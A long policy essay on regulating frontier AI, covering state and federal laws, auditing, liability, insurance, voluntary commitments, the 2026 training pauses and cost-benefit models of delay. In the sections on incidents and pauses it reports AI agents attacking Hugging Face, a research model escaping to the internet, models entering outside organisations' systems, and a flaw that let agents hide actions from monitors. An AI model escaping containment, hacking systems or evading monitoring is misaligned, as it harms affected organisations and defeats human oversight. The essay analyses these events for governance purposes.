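A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, but only $1 million for a first violation in New York. A fine that small won't change a decision about a flagship model, so the state laws depend more on bad publicity and on lawyers using a violation as evidence in later lawsuits.

The state laws also have a gap below the revenue threshold. In New York and Illinois, smaller developers of frontier models must still publish basic information and report incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. Revenue is a poor guide to danger. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that a former OpenAI chief scientist co-founded, at $32 billion before it had a product.

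### What developers have to report

New York and Illinois use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If someone stole Hygeia's weights, its developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was killed or injured as a result.

It is unclear whether the law would cover the best-known AI incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack caused no known injuries, so it would have to qualify under a different clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it. The agents were taking an evaluation of hacking, not deception, so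 lawyers could argue either side. A law written to provide early warnings should be clearer about such a case.

The federal draft does better on this point because it would cover any loss of control, any theft of weights and any failure of a model's safeguards, without requiring an injury. But it would allow 15 days for most reports, while New York and Illinois allow three. The better rule would combine the federal definition with the state deadline. It would also need a minimum level of seriousness, because every successful trick against Hygeia is arguably a failure of its safeguards, and a developer might otherwise send officials hundreds of reports of trivial failures.

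### Auditors and the people who pay them

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own plan, and assesses its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the plan is any good, so if Hygeia's developer promised to run ten easy tests and ran all ten, it could pass. The company may make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which protects trade secrets but makes a careful audit slower. State officials receive a redacted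 copy of the report, and the law doesn't give them a clear right to the full one.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the auditor may still want next year's contract.

There is good experimental evidence on this problem, though it comes from pollution regulation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

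The central fund and the random assignment would be easy enough to copy, since Illinois already charges developers for the cost of running its law. Repeating measurements would be harder. An engineer can retest a chimney in an hour, but a second team might need weeks to repeat a model evaluation, and only a few organisations could supply such a team. Random assignment would also do less to keep auditors independent of the companies if only three or four auditors were qualified.

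California has taken a voluntary approach. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of a bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm from models that a private body had certified. Legislators removed the immunity, which would have been bad for the public because a developer with a certified model would have had much less reason to fix faults it discovered later.

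The bill Newsom approved in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising expert auditors. No company has to hire one. The auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a careful developer could present its audit to a jury, but the victim's lawyer could still point out what the auditor missed.

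A separate California bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register would help with the simplest problem, that anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, but it would do little about who pays auditors.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), proposes a stronger kind of audit. A federal centre would license the auditors, who would have to be independent of the AI industry. They would judge both whether a developer had kept its promises and whether its safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If new information overturned a favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the centre.

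An auditor could therefore conclude that Hygeia was more dangerous than useful, and the developer could still keep selling it, because the audit provisions give no one the power to withdraw a model on that ground. An auditor who found that a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the attorney general, who could ask a court to order compliance.

The draft would also protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since no small auditing firm would accept the risk of a trillion-dollar claim. But this protection would remove one of an auditor's main reasons to be careful. The remaining pressure would come from the centre, which would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to have inadequate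 safeguards.

In exchange for these federal duties, states would lose the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate the release and use of AI, enforce general laws and hear ordinary injury claims. Many provisions of the state laws would be in doubt, and courts would have to decide which ones survive. A rule about testing a model during training looks like regulation of development, while a requirement to publish a report on release day might survive.

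The timing is a more serious problem because, as drafted, the states would lose this power on the day the act became law, but companies would have a year to publish their federal safety plans and hire their first auditors. For up to a year, a developer might have no enforceable safety plan under either system. The federal audits and the limits on the states would both expire after three years, so each company would undergo only about five audits before Congress had to decide whether to continue them.

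Illinois has a gentler way to avoid duplicating federal rules. A developer can satisfy the state law by following a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent, including on audits. The state's own rules remain available if the federal law lapses.

### Negligence and strict liability

The New York and Illinois laws don't let victims sue over a violation, but they leave ordinary injury law in place. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

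Suppose a check on children's doses would cost Hygeia's developer $2 million a year and remove a 10% yearly chance of $50 million in injuries. The expected harm is $5 million a year, more than the check costs, so skipping it would be negligent. The calculation is much harder for a new danger, because the victim has to show a court how likely the harm was and what a careful developer would have done about it.

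Strict liability removes part of that burden, because the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This suits AI in one respect, since the developer knows far more about the model than any patient does. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A patient in Europe will have to prove only that Hygeia was defective and caused the injury, not that its developer was careless.

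However, strict liability can discourage useful products. If Hygeia saves 100 lives and causes two deaths, the developer pays for both deaths but earns only a small part of what the 100 lives are worth to the people saved, so it might withdraw the model.

Causation is an obstacle under both rules. If a criminal uses Hygeia to make a pathogen, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the deaths. New York's law expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The next Congress may make this argument harder for AI agents. Crowell & Moring describe a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, and another from Trahan, that would let people sue the agents' developers and operators over hacking incidents.

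### A company that cannot pay

Both kinds of liability fail when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion causes $1 trillion of harm. Even if the victims take everything the firm owns, they recover at most 1% of their losses. The owners lose $10 billion whether the harm is $10 billion or $1 trillion, so liability gives them no extra incentive to prevent the larger harm.

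Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year, so it is well worth buying, but the firm itself would save much less.

| Situation | Expected saving per year | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 million | Yes |
| Firm under strict liability | $5 million | No |
| Firm under negligence | $10 million | No |
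| Firm with full insurance at a fair price | $500 million | Yes |

Under strict liability, the safeguard halves the firm's chance of losing $10 billion, which saves it $5 million in expected losses. Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive if courts would treat the safeguard as reasonable care. A firm that installed it would then owe nothing even if the catastrophe happened, so it would save the full $10 million. Neither saving is close to $100 million, an example of what economists call the judgment-proof problem.

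The leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion, and one worth $900 billion could in principle cover 90% of the harm. But most of that value rests on investors' hopes of future profits, and it would largely disappear on the day of the catastrophe.

### Insurance and near misses

Compulsory insurance would make a firm pay for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. With full cover at a fair price, the firm in the example would pay $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard. An insurer with that much at stake would probably also send its own inspectors.

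No insurer sells that much cover. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital in 2025 for every kind of risk combined. If the law required a smaller policy of $50 billion, the safeguard would cut the premium by only $25 million. The firm would need about $200 billion of cover before the safeguard paid for itself. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and in 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies.

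Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American reactor operators must each buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give every developer a reason to worry about its least careful competitor. But a fund of that size would cover less than 2% of a trillion-dollar disaster, and the nuclear law caps the industry's liability at roughly the same amount.

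The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example, the firm could not pay for $990 billion of the possible harm. If a warning accident of the same kind happens about once a year, it is 1,000 times as common as the catastrophe. Adding $990 million to the damages for each warning accident would make the firm face the whole expected cost while it could still pay.

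The result depends heavily on that ratio, which nobody knows. If warnings were only 100 times as common as catastrophes, the right amount would be $9.9 billion, enough to destroy the firm after one accident. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages above nine times the ordinary damages. For an accident that caused $10 million of harm, this would usually limit punitive damages to about $90 million, so a legislature would probably have to create a separate penalty.

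Heavy penalties for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them. Aviation has handled this by treating honest reports leniently. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so promptly. Similarly, an AI developer that reported a near miss within 72 hours could pay a much smaller fine than if a journalist had found it first.

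### The first year of enforcement

The enforcement record so far is short. New York and Illinois cannot have fined anyone under their laws, because neither law takes effect until January 2027, and Illinois gives developers until 2028 to hire their first auditors. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

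California's law has been in force the longest. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI had classed the model as High risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's published framework therefore required those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

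The dispute suggests that publication does some good, since outsiders could compare a release with what the company had promised. It also shows the weakness of letting companies write their own promises, because ambiguous wording helps the company. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under the law, so the watchdog group could complain but not sue.

Outsiders have little other information, because the incident reports that developers send to California are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. A year without published incidents could mean that nothing went wrong, that the definition of an incident was too narrow or that companies didn't report what happened.

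### Fast releases and late duties

This regime's main advantage is speed. Hygeia's developer could release the model on the day it published its risk assessment, and patients would not have to wait for an official to read it. An official could not mistakenly keep a good model off the market. Doctors and rival researchers could study the assessment and point out errors, which they couldn't do if it were part of a confidential application to a regulator.

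Somebody has to read the companies' reports, though. In Illinois they go to the state's emergency management agency, which has much more experience with natural disasters than with AI. The agency must review reports of critical incidents, but it isn't required to review the quarterly summaries of risk from models that companies use internally. Those summaries may be the most valuable documents in the scheme, because they could reveal a danger before a model is released. The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for its centre, which could pay for a substantial team to review such reports.

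Disclosure isn't enough if the officials who read it cannot act on it. A New York official who finds an alarming summary may pass it to another agency, but the RAISE Act doesn't give the official the power to suspend the model. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk. This makes the EU's version less permissive than the American ones, but it doesn't delay the release of a model that gives no cause for concern.

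Duties that apply only after harm occurs are tolerable for a wrong diagnosis, because the developer can correct the fault before it injures many others. In an epidemic, the developer would not have to report until 72 hours after it had good reason to believe that people had died, and the lawsuits would follow years later.

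## Voluntary commitments without binding AI rules

At the permissive end of the range, the law places no AI-specific duties on developers. Hygeia's developer might promise to publish a safety plan or admit an auditor, but it could later withdraw the promise. General law would still apply. A patient could sue over a faulty product, prosecutors could charge someone who used Hygeia to break into a computer, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, could act against a company that deceived its customers.

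Laws against deception give some voluntary promises a little legal force. If a developer advertised that it tested every version of its model for knowledge of pathogens but had quietly stopped, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company had openly withdrawn the promise first. The agency is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

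### Why a company might keep its word

A company that breaks a promise can lose customers, staff and political goodwill. Hospitals may avoid a developer they distrust, researchers can leave for a competitor, and legislators may decide that voluntary commitments have failed and write a law.

Suppose Hygeia's developer would suffer $1 billion of these losses if it broke a promise to pause development, while pausing would cost it $400 million a month. It would gain by keeping a promise to pause for two months, but not for three. If a rival had a similar model ready and hospitals were likely to switch to it, each month of pausing might cost $2 billion, and even a one-month pause would not be worth it. Voluntary pauses should therefore be short, especially when the race is close.

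A company that pauses would lose much less ground if every serious competitor kept a joint promise to pause too. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and other developers should then pause related work. Competition law could be an obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to hold back products may look like a cartel.

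### The case for holding back

Nobody knows which of the feared dangers will appear, so early rules can easily target the wrong ones. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1.

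Rules can also cause deaths by keeping a useful technology away from people. Winter and Bullock think regulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that the resulting air pollution probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. If Hygeia is as good as its developer hopes, patients will benefit more the sooner hospitals have it. American rules don't bind Chinese laboratories, so a strict rule might mostly change which country leads.

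These are good reasons for caution, but they don't all support having no rules. SB 1047's threshold would have become outdated because only the legislature could change it, and a regulator could have updated it much faster. Winter and Bullock point out that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They suspect that people who would never regulate AI tacitly assume it won't become very powerful.

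### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on the government's ability to regulate later, an approach they call radical optionality. They see a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, perhaps as much as the industrial revolution did, and great uncertainty about how. If that happens, AI's military uses would make some oversight inevitable, and competent institutions take years to build.

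Companies would publish basic safety information and report sensitive test results to the government in confidence, and audits would follow. Federal law would protect employees who reported serious dangers, even if nobody had broken a law. The government would also expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its testing body, which receives about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. It might keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

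This is slightly stricter than a purely voluntary regime because reporting would be compulsory, but the burden would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

The argument about how much to spend is less convincing. It is that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth its cost if it might help with a transition this important. That reasoning would justify almost any spending on AI policy, so it does little to help officials choose between measures.

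Winter and Bullock's plan also depends on the government acting in time. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, which is a reason to doubt that it could respond quickly to a sudden danger. It would help if Congress followed one of their suggestions and passed conditional rules now that take effect only when something specific happens, such as a test showing that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

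They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. The order against Fable 5, issued less than two months after they published the essay, gives that worry some support.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Because the tests concern hacking, Hygeia might never qualify, even if it could provide detailed information about pathogens.

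Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved had wanted compulsory reviews, but that David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, secured the voluntary version and the shorter window. The window was originally 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the new AI executive order means for businesses that use AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

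These commitments may not be entirely voluntary, since Fenwick points out that the government is also a major customer for many of these systems. Section 3(c) also does not protect companies from other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has kept the resulting framework private and that this has annoyed smaller AI companies. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But if the procedures are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a company followed them.

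### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee reads both sets of findings and has problems fixed. None of the layers sets a danger level at which the company must stop. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts found no formal way to enforce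 it.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board reviews by the January date. These deadlines make the promises easier to test, since in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

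### Attempts to override state laws

The US has little federal law on AI, so states impose most of the binding duties on American developers. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a clause in a budget bill to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

That December, Trump issued an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would override restrictive state laws, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the plan depends on Congress and the courts. Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has since intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

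Supporters of federal pre-emption, the replacement of state rules with federal ones, want to spare companies 50 conflicting sets of duties. Such conflicts could become a problem, but the main state laws on frontier models are still very similar. Winter and Bullock think Congress should first decide on a federal approach and then remove the state laws that conflict with it, as it has with earlier technologies. After the midterms, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, according to Lau and colleagues.

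### From Seoul to Anthropic's change of policy

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

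About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and took until August to finish it. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the safety tests. Google said it had kept them. The commitments got many companies to write down their policies, which gave outsiders something to hold them to, but each company set its own thresholds and could change them.

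In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may end up building the most advanced models.

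That argument is reasonable, but it applies to nearly every company in a close race. The promise therefore disappeared when the public most needed it, since a company with a comfortable lead gives up much less by pausing.

### The pauses of 2026

Five months later, both companies began pausing some of their work. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which software rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

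| Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Resumed case by case; many Astra workloads still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | The same attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; announced on 18 August |
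| OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned RL run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its models' entry into three organisations' systems | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, by its account of 31 August |
| OpenAI | A research model's escape to the internet in September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

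No AI law required these pauses, and they were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from the company's new security measures and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop work on any system it can't sufficiently safeguard, and it cites the August pause as proof that it means this.

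The September pause also produced useful results. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown routes to the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI closed the escape routes, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version.

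However, every pause in the table followed a failure or a warning sign, and the company itself decided when it was safe to resume. The September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, despite the safeguards the company had added in August. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

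The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement, published on 23 October, that work resumed on 1 October. A competitor that had slowed down because of the pause could have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again.

The pauses are weak evidence of how a company behaves when a rival is pulling ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with security failures that summer, so neither had to pause while the other worked normally. Both also faced investigations and talk of new laws. Fear of regulation may have contributed to the pauses, and it would have less effect if governments ruled regulation out.

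### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on each frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate internationally, but giving evaluators this access was the only step he committed Anthropic to taking unilaterally.

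Anthropic began doing this within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work and the company was also using SecureBio and Accenture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. They generally can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance. METR can tell the public if it thinks the company has removed too much.

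Such removals limited what readers could check in a separate METR project. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on about 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question that even its own team found uncertain.

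The finding also means that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. This didn't break a promise, because he had asked for coordinated restraint. But it shows that his appeal had had little effect by October, even at his own company.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. These ties are a weakness, but few people outside the industry could do the work, and METR's disclosure of the redactions suggests some independence.

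SE Gyges' more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an agency with legal powers. METR can warn the public about a dangerous training run, but it can't order Anthropic to stop. In June Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such a law could guarantee the evaluators' access and give a regulator the power to act on what they found.

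## Weighing the cost of delay against the reduction in risk

OpenAI gave up a little progress for slightly more safety when it paused training for 11 days in September 2026. A moratorium is the same trade on a far larger scale, and simple arithmetic helps show when that trade is worthwhile.

### A model of one year's delay

Let *p* be the chance that AI development ends in catastrophe if it proceeds now, *r* the amount by which a year's delay lowers that chance, and *b* the share of AI's benefits that the delay loses. If success is worth *V*, proceeding now is worth (1 − *p*)*V* on average. Waiting is worth (1 − *p* + *r*)(1 − *b*)*V*. So delay pays if

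*r* > *b*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)

With *p* at 10% and *b* at 1%, a year of delay has to cut the risk by about 0.91 percentage points. The table gives the required cut, in percentage points, for other values of *p* and *b*.

| Share of benefits lost (*b*) | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 3% | Impossible | 2.78 | 1.55 |

*b* is 1% if the benefits arrive evenly over 100 years and then stop. If they last forever but people discount the future at 3% a year, a year's delay loses about 3% of their value. In that case, someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject a year's delay even if it would remove the risk entirely.

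The formula assumes that there are only two outcomes, success and a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, and that the danger comes once, at the moment of development. It assumes that the delay lasts exactly a year, that everyone obeys it, and that it changes nothing except *r* and *b*, so no rival catches up and no other danger grows. It also counts everyone's gains equally, treats a 10% chance of losing everything as no worse than a certain loss of 10%, and takes all three numbers as known, though nobody has measured *r*. OpenAI's September pause uncovered real escape routes, but no one can say by how many percentage points finding them reduced the risk.

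Relaxing some of these assumptions changes the required cut in risk a lot. *V* has to include everything a catastrophe would destroy, but the delay may postpone only the part that AI would add. If what people already have is worth nine times what AI would add, and the delay loses 1% of the addition, the required cut falls from 0.91 percentage points to about 0.09.

A moratorium that doesn't cover every project has to remove a larger share of the risk from those it does cover. Suppose half of the 10% risk comes from laboratories that obey the moratorium and half from secret projects. The total risk still has to fall by 0.91 points, but the whole reduction must come from the five points that the moratorium covers. A one-year moratorium would have to remove 18% of the covered risk instead of 9%. If the secret projects used the time to catch up and added half a point of risk, it would have to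 remove 28%.

Safety work may also bring diminishing returns. If each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the first year cuts it from 10% to 9%, which is just enough to justify the delay when *b* is 1%. The second year cuts it by 0.9 percentage points, but justifying that year would take about 0.92, so governments should wait one year and then proceed.

### Slow drugs and nearly perfect cars

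The harm from delay is better documented in medicine than in AI. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years of life, two-fifths of their lowest estimate of the years saved.

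The harm from delay can be harder to judge for individual drugs. In the 1970s William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", argued that around 10,000 Americans were dying each year because the FDA had not approved practolol, a heart drug that British doctors already used. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Other drugs in its class were safer and did save lives, so Wardell's argument held for the class even though practolol was a poor example.

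In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over several decades, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of the futures they simulated, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. A car that is slightly safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day, and developers can improve it while it is in use.

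Both precedents support releasing Hygeia as soon as it outperforms the doctors, provided the released version only reads scans. They are much weaker evidence about frontier development as a whole. Officials can count the deaths from a bad drug or a bad car and then withdraw it. Neither estimate includes a small chance of existential catastrophe, which is the main reason people propose a moratorium.

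### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accounts for the chance that superintelligence kills everyone and still mostly favours speed. He likens superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people alive today and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He assumes that everyone dies at once if superintelligence goes badly. If it goes well, he assumes medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

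Launching now then gives more expected years of life than never launching if 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of survival exceeds 40 years, which it does unless the risk is above 97%. The threshold is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety improves. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting the future.

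| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

These waits follow from nearly the same condition as the one-year model, with *b* at about 2.5%, because about one person in 40 dies each year and misses the long life. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile under his formula only if the initial risk is above about 19%. At an initial risk of 10%, he would launch immediately, whereas a year's delay was just worthwhile when *b* was 1%.

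Other inputs can also change the result. At a 50% starting risk and 1% yearly progress, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch at once. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

He advises moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from weaker ones. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until it arrives. The work then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the year after that. The best pause is nine months if the risk starts at 20% and 16 months if it starts at 50%. If people could also speed up development, the best choice in the model would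 be to skip the five years entirely. That conclusion depends on the burst of safety progress, and nobody has tested the assumed 70% rate.

Bostrom grants that none of this settles policy. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries that a government moratorium with a national security exemption would move AI development into the military, and that a worldwide ban might never end. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

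### How much more money is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer. Jones, a Stanford economist, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so they should use the AI. As they get richer, they value life more, and they should stop once the harm from the risk equals the benefit from growth.

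How long a society would accept the risk from AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the society continues for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and runs a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, it stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Both results assume a yearly risk of about 1%. At 2% the society never starts, because the risk is as bad as losing 12% of income a year, while growth adds only 10%.

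On the more cautious assumption, even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing only from 6 units a year to a ceiling of 7. At Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth would supply half of that gain anyway. He finds that infinite wealth justifies a one-off extinction risk of at most 7%.

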